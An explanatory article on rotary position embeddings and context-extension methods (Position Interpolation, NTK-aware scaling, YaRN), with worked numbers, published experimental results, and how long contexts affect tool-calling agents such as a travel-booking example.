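# YaRN, rotary-embedding scaling and the reliability of tool-calling agents in long contexts

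## Rotary position embedding and the context of a tool-calling agent

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a language model the position of each word in a text. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and many of today's long-input models use it or a variant of it. A model trained with RoPE on texts of a certain length tends to fail on longer ones. One remedy is YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method". In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) slowed some of the rotations in Llama 2, a Meta model with a trained length of about 4,000 tokens, then trained it a little further and ran it on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

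A tool-calling agent is a language model that repeatedly requests calls to outside programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each round adds text to its input, so these agents are among the heaviest users of long contexts. An agent's reliability depends on three quantities. The supported length is the longest input the developer says the model accepts. The usable length is the longest input at which the model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of having made no mistake falls below a chosen level, usually one half. YaRN directly raises the supported length, but its effect on the other two has to be determined by experiment.

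### Tokens, the context window and attention

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Software converts the text into a list of integers, one per token, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one request. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that the window covers both input and output. An input of 120,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window therefore leaves 8,000 for the answer.

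The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Tokens exchange information through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) built the transformer, the design behind most current language models, on this operation. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To update the token at position m, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including m, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It then divides each dot product by √D, where D is the number of entries in each query or key, which gives one score for each of those tokens.

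The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights add up to one, each additional token in the window reduces the weights of the others, if only slightly.

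Nothing in this procedure depends on word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" supply the same keys and values, and their sum is the same in any order. But *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) notes that a model whose tokens can attend only to earlier tokens can learn something about position from that restriction alone. Most designs still supply position explicitly. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first layer. Rotary embedding instead acts on the queries and keys inside attention.

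### How the rotation works

Take the D entries of a query or key two at a time. Each pair of numbers gives the coordinates of an arrow on a flat plane. For a token at position m, the model turns the arrow of pair d by the angle

m·θ_d, where θ_d = b^(−2d/D) and d = 0, 1, …, D/2 − 1.

The developer chooses the constant b, called the base; Su and colleagues used 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token for any base, and each later pair turns more slowly than the previous one by a fixed ratio. (Su and colleagues number the pairs from 1 and subtract 1 in the exponent, which gives the same speeds.) Turning an arrow does not change its length, and the value vectors do not turn.

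The point of the construction is what happens to the score. Suppose that before any turning, pair d of the query has length |q| and direction α, and pair d of the key has length |k| and direction β. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. With the query at position m and the key at position n, the pair contributes

|q||k| · cos[(α + m·θ_d) − (β + n·θ_d)]
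= |q||k| · cos[(α − β) + (m − n)·θ_d].

The two positions appear only as the difference m − n. The full score is the sum of these terms over all the pairs, divided by √D, so it also depends on position only through m − n. A query at position 12 and a key at position 9 give the same score as the same two vectors at positions 9,012 and 9,009.

The angles also contain no learned parameters, since they depend only on b, D and the position. Anyone can therefore change a trained model's rotation speeds without altering its weights, and YaRN and related methods rely on this. However, training fitted the weights to the original speeds.

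The wavelength of pair d, 2π/θ_d, is the number of tokens over which the pair makes a full turn, and it is often easier to think about than the angle. Wu and colleagues give an example with Llama 3's base of 500,000, D = 128 and an input of 32,768 tokens. The fastest pair makes about 5,215 turns over that input, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 32,768 tokens |
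|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 5,215 |
| 16 | 167 | 196 |
| 32 | 4,443 | 7.4 |
| 48 | 118,000 | 0.28 |
| 63 | 2.56 million | 0.013 |

The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens sharply, but their angles repeat. At a distance of 44 tokens, pair 0 has completed seven turns and is almost exactly back at its starting angle. The slow pairs do not repeat within the input, but they barely move from one token to the next. In this example, 22 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. Problems beyond the trained length begin with these pairs, because a longer input would bring them to angles that 32,768 tokens cannot produce.

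Raising the base slows every pair except pair 0, and it slows the slowest pairs most. With the original base of 10,000, pair 63 would have a wavelength of about 54,000 tokens instead of 2.56 million.

### Four terms from the experiments

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The average includes every token, and a model can guess many of them from the last few words, so a low perplexity on a long text is weak evidence that the model uses the distant parts of it.

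Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less text than the original training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 400 steps to extend its context by a factor of 16. Rescaling the rotations without fine-tuning is called zero-shot extension.

Retrieval tests directly measure whether a model can use distant parts of its context. In a passkey test, the experimenter hides a random number in a long stretch of filler and asks the model for it. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the hidden item is a sentence. Varying the length of the filler and the depth of the item shows where retrieval fails. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) object in *LongFuncEval* that many tests of long inputs are simple and synthetic and leave out tool calling.

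To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which software stores in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If a method changes the rotation speeds partway through a session, keys cached after rotation no longer match the new ones, because they were rotated at the old speeds. Peng and colleagues advise caching keys before rotation.

### A booking session, step by step

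In Bolin's description of a tool-calling agent, a surrounding program sends the model a prompt and inspects the output. If the output requests a tool call, the program carries out the call, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message to the user.

Travel booking is a good example because researchers have built tests around it. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes 43 Booking.com functions for hotels, flights, car rental, attractions and taxis. An agent with functions like these might help a traveller who wants a New York hotel with a pool and free wifi on certain dates, and a flight there.

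Before the traveller types a word, the context window already holds the tool descriptions. Each one gives a function's name, purpose and arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields. The number of tokens they take up depends heavily on how wordy they are. Kate and colleagues fitted 49 tools into about 8,000 tokens and 741 into 120,000, or roughly 165 tokens per tool. *Scale to many tools with tool search*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a range of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. In a heavier example from Anthropic, 58 tools from five workplace services take up about 55,000 tokens, including 21,000 for the 11 tools for the messaging service Slack. Some agents now search the catalogue and load only the few tools a request needs, which typically cuts the tokens used by over 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*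 documentation.

The traveller's request adds perhaps fifty tokens to the context. The model then calls a destination search for "New York", which returns a list of matching places, each with an identifier. A real search may return several places for one city, such as downtown, the airports and attractions. Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one so that each task would have a single correct path. A second call returns the available search filters as codes, such as facility::433 for a pool and facility::107 for free wifi. To call the hotel search, the model must combine the identifier from the first result, the codes from the second and the dates from the traveller's message.

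The hotel search returns a list of records with nested fields. The flight search returns a list of offers, each with a long string of letters and digits. A follow-up call about one flight has to reproduce its string exactly, and some argument values in this benchmark approach 600 characters.

The average task in Zhong and colleagues' collection takes only about five calls, but the results of those calls fill the context window. Kate and colleagues tested models on responses from the same service at sizes from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. They merged several real responses to reach those sizes, so the figures are not typical of a single call. However, they also report that in extreme cases one response from a real tool will not fit in a 128,000-token window. If each of five results ran to 10,000 tokens, a session that opened with 8,000 tokens of tool descriptions and one short request would reach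 about 58,000 tokens before the model wrote its answer.

Then the traveller replies that the flight should leave a day earlier. The agent runs the flight search again, and the new results are added to the context window, where the old ones remain although they no longer apply. Bolin mentions that a coding agent could make hundreds of calls before the model returns to the user. The prompt keeps growing unless the surrounding program shortens the history, as OpenAI's does past a set threshold.

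Each request also resends the accumulated prompt, so the total text sent over a session grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The computation need not grow that fast, because the provider can reuse its work on the old prompt as long as the new one begins with an exact copy of it. This is called prompt caching. Changing the list of tools mid-session breaks the match. Designers therefore have a practical reason to leave everything in place, including results that nobody needs any more, and add only to the end.

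Mistakes also persist. If the model copies the identifier of the wrong destination, a live booking service would accept it without warning because the identifier is valid. The hotel search would then return a well-formed list of hotels in the wrong place, and later steps would build on it. Zhong and colleagues' benchmark is more forgiving, since a wrong call there returns an error message and the model can try again.

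## Why models fail beyond their trained length, and the first fixes

Models with rotary embedding fail abruptly past their trained length, although in theory a longer input should do little harm. The score between two tokens depends on their positions only through the distance between them, and a long text is full of short distances that were common in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, past its trained length of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity on books rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, roughly that of an untrained model. The model also answered a question at position 3,000 incorrectly even when the evidence was only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900.

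### Angles that never occurred in training

The usual explanation starts with the pairs that rotate slowly. Llama 2 has D = 128, a base of 10,000 and a trained length L of 4,096 tokens, so pair d has a wavelength of 2π·10,000^(d/64) tokens. Pair 45, with a wavelength of 4,080 tokens, just completes a full turn during training. Pairs 46 to 63, 18 of the 64, have wavelengths longer than L and never complete one. The slowest covers only 27 degrees. At a distance of 8,192 tokens it would reach 54 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. Pair 0 doesn't have this problem because it passes through every angle hundreds of times within the trained length.

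Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, call this boundary the critical dimension. They count single entries instead of pairs, and find that 92 of Llama 2's 128 entries complete a turn and 36 do not. At a given trained length, a larger base increases the number of pairs that do not complete a turn. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, count 29 such pairs out of 64 in Llama-3-8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a trained length of 8,192.

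A few unfamiliar angles can do so much damage because training keeps the sum of the 64 cosine terms reasonable at distances up to L but doesn't constrain it further out. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues fitted a sum of this form to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but went beyond 8,000 outside it. The points were not a real model's scores, but the example shows how terms that cancel in one range can add up to a large value in another.

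The softmax then makes the problem worse, because it gives a score 10 higher than another about 22,000 times the weight. The model scores the token at position 3,000 against the tokens at the start of the text as well as the one at 2,900. If one of those distant scores becomes far too large, almost no weight remains for the evidence nearby.

Peng and colleagues add that the slow pairs may encode absolute as well as relative position in practice. A pair that never completes a turn has a different angle at every distance from the first token, so a network could use that angle to infer absolute position. They presume that networks do this but do not measure it.

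Liu and colleagues tested the unseen-angle account by lowering the base instead of raising it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at its original length with smaller bases, which make the slow pairs rotate faster. They calculated that the slowest pair should cover a quarter turn within 4,096 tokens at a base of 2,608, a half turn at 1,304 and a full turn at 652. Performance on longer texts improved only slightly as the base fell from 10,000 to 8,000, moderately down to 2,608, and more sharply from there to 652. At a base of 500, every pair completes a turn in training, and perplexity degraded smoothly past 48,000 tokens with no breaking point. The tested bases included the three predicted values, so the results match the predicted thresholds only loosely, but the direction of the change is what the account implies. The original base of 10,000 was the worst choice for fine-tuning, and either raising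 or lowering it helped.

A tiny base is still a poor remedy. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) points out that rapidly repeating angles no longer grow steadily with distance, and that such models handle local text but do badly at generation and at learning from examples in the prompt. These weaknesses can go unnoticed because perplexity on long texts stays low. Unseen angles may also not fully explain why models fail beyond their trained length. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that removing these angles disturbs attention to distant text in other ways.

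### Position Interpolation

One could simply train on longer texts and let the weights adapt. Chen and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on texts of 8,192 tokens. After 10,000 steps, the greatest distance at which the model could find a passkey had increased from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

Their alternative, Position Interpolation, leaves the trained range of angles alone and squeezes the longer text into it. Let the scale factor s be the extended length divided by the trained length. The method replaces position m by m/s before computing the rotation, so the angle that pair d contributes for two tokens at positions m and n becomes

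(m − n)·θ_d / s.

With s = 16, Llama 2's position 65,536 gets the angles that position 4,096 used to have, so no pair leaves its trained range. The model does encounter new fractional positions, such as 1/16 and 2/16, but these fall between familiar ones, and cosines are smooth. Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a score at a fractional position can stray from a straight line between its neighbours. This bound is about 600 times smaller than the known bound on scores outside the trained range. Because the two bounds apply to different quantities, the comparison is a reason to expect stability but only weak evidence of how well a model will perform.

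A developer known as kaiokendev independently arrived at the same idea and used it to extend a model's context from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, describing the method in a blog post shortly before Chen and colleagues released their paper. Equation 9 in Peng and colleagues' paper misprints the rule as s·m, which would speed the rotations up. Their appendix gives the correct form, as does a blog post on YaRN by EleutherAI, a research group that one of them belongs to.

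Position Interpolation needs some fine-tuning, but not much. Without any, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity on books of 16 at s = 4 and 112 at s = 8, compared with 7.2 for the original model at its own length. After 1,000 steps both extended models were below 7. In the passkey test, 200 steps were enough to reach the full target length, even at 32,768 tokens. (The bar was low, as a distance counted if the model succeeded in at least 20 percent of attempts.)

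The drawback is that every pair slows down, including the fast ones that didn't need to. At s = 16, the fastest pair turns by 1/16 of a radian between adjacent tokens instead of 1, or 3.6 degrees instead of 57. Suppose a query and key point in the same direction in that pair before rotation. Without scaling, moving the key one token away cuts the pair's contribution by 46 percent. At s = 16, the same move cuts it by 0.2 percent, so the model has a much weaker signal for telling a word from its neighbour.

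Results on short tasks are consistent with this. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and LLaMA 7B's score on it fell from 76.1 to 73.2 at s = 4, 69.8 at s = 8 and 64.7 at s = 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may depend on close attention to word order. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell only from 78.9 to 77.2 at s = 16.

Peng and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier fine-tunes at roughly s = 8, after which output quality fell. That seems too strict as a hard limit, because Chen and colleagues' s = 16 model could find passkeys across its window and predicted books better with 32,768 tokens of context than with 2,048. But its perplexity on mathematical papers rose from 2.24 at 16,384 tokens to 2.48 at 32,768, and its BoolQ score dropped by a large amount.

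### NTK-aware scaling

In 2023, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a different compromise: slowing the slow pairs a lot and the fast pairs hardly at all. The method is called NTK-aware scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to that theory, a network given a single number as input has trouble learning fine detail unless the encoding of that number contains rapidly varying components. A token's position is a single number, and the rapidly varying components of its encoding are the fast rotary pairs, which Position Interpolation weakens.

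The new method leaves the positions as they are and replaces the base b with a larger base b′. Two conditions fix its value. The fastest pair must keep its speed, and the slowest must slow down by the full factor s, as it would under Position Interpolation. The first condition takes care of itself, because the base does not affect pair 0. The slowest pair is d = D/2 − 1, for which 2d/D = (D − 2)/D. Its wavelength has to grow by a factor of s, so

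b′^((D−2)/D) = s · b^((D−2)/D),

and raising both sides to the power D/(D − 2) gives

b′ = b · s^(D/(D−2)).

For Llama 2 at s = 16, the exponent is 128/126 and the new base is about 167,000. Pairs between the two ends slow by a factor of s^(2d/(D−2)), which rises gradually from 1 to s as d increases.

That gradual rise is also the method's weakness. A pair that never completed a turn in training needs the full factor of 16 to stay within its old range, but only one such pair gets it. Pair 46, for example, covered 87 percent of a turn in training. NTK-aware scaling slows it by a factor of 7.6, so it exceeds that range after 7.6 × 4,096, or about 31,000 tokens, well short of the intended 65,536.

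| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens, original base | Slowed by, at s = 16 | First unseen angle (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 1 | none |
| 32 | 6.5 | 4.1 | none |
| 46 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 31,000 |
| 55 | 0.24 | 11.3 | 46,000 |
| 63 | 0.075 | 16 | 65,536 |

The nominal s therefore overstates the real extension, and Peng and colleagues advise setting it higher than the desired extension. The gap appears in their tests on LLaMA 7B, where they applied both methods without fine-tuning and measured perplexity on ten long documents. Because LLaMA's trained length is shorter, pair 41 is the first that fails to complete a turn. The third column below gives the length at which that pair would leave its trained range under NTK-aware scaling.

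| s | Nominal length | First unseen angle | NTK-aware, half the nominal length | NTK-aware, nominal length | Position Interpolation, nominal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 3,200 | 4.08 | 5.97 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 5,000 | 3.84 | over 10 | 6.18 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 7,900 | 4.24 | over 10 | over 10 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 12,400 | 6.85 | over 10 | over 100 |

In every row, NTK-aware scaling gets worse between half the nominal length and the full length. At s = 16 it has already begun to worsen at 16,384 tokens, which is also past the length where the first unseen angle appears. At large s, however, it performs far better than Position Interpolation well inside the nominal length. At s = 16 and 8,192 tokens, its perplexity was 5.22, while Position Interpolation's was over 100.

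After fine-tuning, neither NTK-aware scaling nor interpolation was better on every test. EleutherAI summarizes the comparison more simply, saying that NTK-aware scaling wins without fine-tuning and loses with it. After 400 steps at s = 16, the NTK-aware model had lower perplexity at every tested length up to 16,384 tokens, where it scored 3.21 against the interpolated model's 3.97. At 32,768 tokens its perplexity jumped to 8.49, while the interpolated model's improved to 3.57. The NTK-aware model also kept more of its short-text ability. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation, the original model scored 77.8, the NTK-aware one 73.9 and the interpolated one 70.2.

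### Raising the base by hand

A developer can also skip the formula and pick a larger base. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when they adapted Llama 2 for programming. They fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens and found stable behaviour up to 100,000 tokens.

This is the same operation as NTK-aware scaling with s left unstated. Solving the formula for s gives 100^(126/128), or about 93. (Peng and colleagues list 88.6, which does not follow from their formula at D = 128.) But pair 46 slows by a factor of only 27, so it reaches the edge of its trained range at about 112,000 tokens, well short of the 381,000 that stretching 4,096 tokens by 93 would give. Peng and colleagues' measurements of the 7-billion-parameter model agree well with the lower figure. Its perplexity rose from 2.54 at 98,304 tokens to 2.71 at 131,072, and it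 found passkeys reliably up to about 112,000. The 13-billion-parameter version did so up to 128,000, so the limit is not sharp.

Liu and colleagues used this reasoning to make a general prediction of the context limit for models fine-tuned at their original length with a larger base. The predicted limit is the new wavelength of the first pair that did not complete a turn in the original training. For Llama 2 this is 2π·b′^(92/128), where b′ is the larger base, so a base of 1,000,000 gives about 129,000 tokens. The predictions matched the lengths at which perplexity began to rise in several sizes of Llama 2. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a review, cautions against treating the formula as a hard limit for other models.

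The people who first raised the base by hand had a different reason. Rozière and colleagues wanted to reduce a bias towards nearby tokens. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, found that Llama 2, even after extensive training on long sequences with its original base, could not repeat the first sentence of an input beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. They blamed this on rotary scores, which tend to shrink with distance. With a base of 500,000, the model could do the task across its full 32,768-token window, and Position Interpolation could not match it. Easier measures did not show this difference, since the two had almost identical perplexities on books, at 6.32 and 6.34, and both passed the passkey test perfectly.

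Larger bases have since become standard in long-context training. The NTK formula often serves as a starting point, but it does not reliably give the best value. (Some papers credit the formula to Dynamic NTK, a variant that recalculates s as the input grows.) In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), the formula gave a base of about 4 million for extending a Llama 3 model to 64,000 tokens, but 8 million worked better. For a further extension to 512,000 tokens, the formula gave 64 million, and the final model used 128 million. By contrast, *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports that the formula's increase from 1 million to 4 million was enough to go from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in models that also read images.

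Some trial and error is hard to avoid because s alone controls all 64 pairs. Slowing Llama 2's pair 46 by the full factor of 16 requires a nominal s of about 45. The slowest pair then slows by a factor of about 45, nearly three times as much as it needs, and pairs that had already completed a turn slow further without extending the range. YaRN avoids this by scaling pairs differently according to their wavelength.

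## How YaRN works

YaRN makes two changes to a trained model. It slows each rotary pair's rotation by an amount that depends on how the pair's wavelength compares with the trained length, and it multiplies every attention score by a constant greater than one. A program can compute both the slowdowns and the constant from the base b, the vector size D, the trained length L and the scale factor s, before processing the first token.

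### The ramp

The developer bloc97, who had proposed NTK-aware scaling, published the first part separately as "NTK-by-parts". For each pair d, the program does three things.

1. It computes how many turns the pair makes within the trained length: r = L/λ_d, where the wavelength λ_d is 2π·b^(2d/D).
2. It converts r into a number γ between 0 and 1. If r is below α, γ = 0. If r is above β, γ = 1. In between, γ = (r − α)/(β − α).
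3. It sets the new speed to θ′_d = (1 − γ)·θ_d/s + γ·θ_d.

A pair with γ = 1 keeps its original speed, and a pair with γ = 0 slows by the full factor s, as under Position Interpolation. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that α = 1 and β = 32 work well for the Llama models. The lower threshold separates out the pairs that never completed a turn in training, and the upper one keeps the fast pairs from being slowed. Both thresholds are defined relative to the trained length, so they do not change with s.

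For Llama 2, r is 652 for pair 0 and falls by about 13 percent from each pair to the next. It drops below 32 at pair 21 and below 1 at pair 46. Pairs 0 to 20 therefore keep their speeds, pairs 21 to 45 get a blend, and pairs 46 to 63 slow by the full factor.

Pair 30, for example, has a wavelength of about 471 tokens, so r = 4,096/471 = 8.69 and γ = 7.69/31 = 0.248. At s = 16, YaRN reduces the pair's speed to 0.752/16 + 0.248 = 0.295 of the original, which lengthens its wavelength to about 1,600 tokens.

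| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | r | γ | Slowed by, YaRN | Slowed by, NTK-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 112 | 36.7 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 229 | 17.9 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 471 | 8.7 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 35 | 968 | 4.2 | 0.10 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 1,987 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 0 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

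Under this scheme, no dimension pair reaches a rotation angle unseen in training before position 65,536, so setting s to 16 covers the full 16 times the trained length.

The linear ramp between the thresholds has no theoretical basis. In a discussion on the project's GitHub page, *inv_freq seems not calculated right*, one of YaRN's developers called the ramp arbitrary and said a sudden step could have worked instead. They chose a ramp because a neural network might handle a jump badly. The discussion began when a user noticed that the first version of the paper described blending wavelengths, while the code blended speeds. The two methods give very different results in the middle of the range, where blending wavelengths would slow pair 30 by a factor of 12.3 and blending speeds slows it by a factor of 3.4. Another participant compared them on LLaMA 7B at s = 48 without fine-tuning. Blending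 speeds did better on inputs below about 8,000 tokens, and blending wavelengths did better on longer ones.

Common software uses a slightly different ramp. The YaRN function in Hugging Face Transformers' *modeling rope utils* (2024) finds the same two end points, but its ramp is linear in the pair number d instead of in r. For Llama 2, the ramp runs from pair 20 to pair 46, and pair 30 keeps 0.64 of its speed instead of 0.295. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, uses the same ramp and credits the YaRN project's own code, so the published experiments may well have used this version.

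### The attention temperature

The second change divides every score by a temperature t before the softmax, so that the score becomes q·k/(t√D). For LLaMA and Llama 2, Peng and colleagues recommend

√(1/t) = 0.1·ln(s) + 1.

At s = 16, √(1/t) is 1.277, so 1/t is 1.63. Multiplying every score by 1.63 widens the gaps between scores by 63 percent. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give weights of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

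Lowering t always sharpens attention in this way unless the scores are all equal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves this using entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Entropy rises with t at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, under the current weights, divided by t³, and this variance is positive whenever the scores differ.

A long input gives some reason to sharpen attention, because every extra token takes a little weight from the rest. If one relevant token scores 8 higher than all the others, which tie, it gets 42 percent of the weight among 4,096 tokens but only 4 percent among 65,536. Multiplying the scores by 1.63 raises its share in the longer input to 88 percent, more than it had in the shorter one. With a lead smaller than about 4.4, the same multiplier would not fully make up for the added tokens, so this dilution explains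 why the scores are scaled up but not by how much.

Peng and colleagues found the formula for t by fitting a curve to experimental results. They applied the ramp to LLaMA models of four sizes without fine-tuning and looked for the value of √(1/t) that gave the lowest perplexity at each s. They also checked s = 8 on 896 documents of about 16,000 tokens each. The best value was close to the predicted 1.208 and varied little between documents or between early and late positions. The formula also worked fairly well for Llama 2, but it doesn't suit every model family unchanged. For Mistral-7B, EleutherAI reports a coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.1, which would multiply scores by 1.43 at s = 16. EleutherAI recommends trying a few small fine-tuning runs on a new model and using the results to set α, β and t.

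Code can apply the temperature without overhead or changes to the attention routine by multiplying the stored sines and cosines by √(1/t). This scales both the query and the key by that factor, which multiplies their dot product by 1/t. The shortcut fails if the model rotates only part of each query and key, as DeepSeek-V2 does, because the unrotated part isn't scaled. According to *Limitations of the current YaRN RoPE implementation and how to fix them*, a discussion among developers, DeepSeek's code instead multiplies the whole attention score by 1/t.

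Other researchers have proposed different temperature rules, and theory does not clearly favour any of them. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) groups the rules by how the multiplier grows with the context length n. In published rules, it grows as the square root of log n, as log n or, in YaRN's case, as (log n)². Hayase and Karakida prove that the right multiplier depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. If the multiplier is too small, attention does not separate the leading tokens, and if it is too large, attention collapses onto a single token.

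Their measurements conflict. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat, an Alibaba model, beyond its trained length of 8,192, perplexity was lowest at powers between 2 and 2.5, close to YaRN's. When they trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch and let it learn its own temperatures, the best fit was 0.4 to 0.5. The power of 2 is also a poor guide to YaRN's behavior at the scale factors people use. YaRN's multiplier expands to 1 + 0.2·ln(s) + 0.01·(ln s)², and at s = 16 the squared term contributes only 0.08 of the 0.63 increase.

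A single temperature may not suit every attention head. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one head in the first layer of Llama-3-8B spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, and over more as the input grows, while a head in layer 29 attends to only one or two tokens at any input length. They trained separate rotation speeds and a separate temperature for each head, starting from YaRN's values, and extended the model's context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

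The main test was RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks. At 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 82.4, the model with YaRN 75.8 and the one with learned settings 82.1. That comparison favours the learned settings, which had 100 training samples while YaRN had none. In a fairer comparison, both versions were trained on the same amount of book text, and the model itself was also updated. At 64,000 tokens, YaRN scored 61.6 and the learned settings 69.1.

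### Letting s follow the input

A fixed s has a cost on short inputs. With s = 16, Llama 2 runs with slowed rotations and sharpened attention even on a 500-token question that the original model could handle as it was. It also fails abruptly once the input passes s·L. Dynamic scaling, which the developer emozilla proposed on Reddit, recomputes s at every step as

s = max(1, l/L),

where l is the current length of the input. Llama 2 would run unmodified up to 4,096 tokens, with s = 2 at 8,192 and s = 4 at 16,384.

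Peng and colleagues measured the benefit of dynamic scaling on LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning. At 2,048 tokens, YaRN with s fixed at 16 had a perplexity of 4.61, while dynamic YaRN matched the original model's 4.05. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 4.18 with fixed s and 3.65 with dynamic s. The gap closed at 32,768 tokens, where both methods use the same s and had a perplexity of 3.45.

The difficulty is the key-value cache, because keys stored after rotation keep their old angles when s changes. Between a query at position m, turned at the new speed θ′, and a stored key at position n, turned at the old speed θ, the angle is

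m·θ′ − n·θ = (m − n)·θ′ − n·(θ − θ′).

The second term is an error that grows with the key's position n, so the score no longer depends on distance alone. In Llama 2, for example, a key stored at position 4,000, when s was 1, is 4,192 tokens away from a query at position 8,192, when s is 2. But in every fully slowed pair, the angle between them is the one for a distance of 192 tokens.

The remedy is to store keys before rotation and rotate all of them at the current speeds whenever s changes. This adds some work at each step, and the result still does not exactly match a fresh run, because keys in the second layer and above depend on the output of lower layers, which the model computed under the old s. In an agent's session, every tool call past the trained length would change s. vLLM avoids these changes by computing a single table of sines and cosines for one fixed s.

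### The 2023 experiments

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on PG19, a collection of books, which they cut into segments of about 64,000 tokens. They trained the s = 16 models for 400 steps with 64 segments per step, or about 1.7 billion tokens in total. For s = 32, they started from the finished s = 16 models and trained for 200 more steps on segments of the same length, because they lacked the computing power for longer ones.

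They then measured perplexity on ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical text.

| Model | s | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 3.51 | 2.65 | 2.42 | over 10 |
| 7B | 32 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 13B | 16 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.29 | over 10 |
| 13B | 32 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.24 |

The s = 16 models broke down somewhere past 65,536 tokens, as expected from the ramp, so YaRN had raised the length limit but not removed it. The s = 32 models worked at twice the length of any text in their fine-tuning. This is probably because, at s = 32, position 131,072 gives the fully slowed pairs the same angles that position 4,096 gave them in the original training.

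A second experiment compared the methods on LLaMA 7B at s = 16, with and without 400 steps of fine-tuning. The last column gives the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25.

| Method | Perplexity at 32,768, no fine-tuning | Perplexity at 32,768, fine-tuned | MMLU, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 35.7 |
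| Position Interpolation | over 100 | 3.57 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware | over 10 | 8.49 | 27.7 |
| Ramp only | over 10 | 2.81 | 32.7 |
| YaRN (ramp and temperature) | 3.45 | 2.77 | 30.0 |

The table separates the effects of YaRN's two parts, the ramp and the temperature. Without fine-tuning, YaRN's perplexity was usable only with the temperature. At 16,384 tokens, the ramp alone had a perplexity over 10, worse than NTK-aware scaling's 6.85. After fine-tuning, the ramp accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the temperature lowered perplexity by only 0.04. The version with the temperature also lost more on MMLU than the version without it. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that YaRN has "no downsides".

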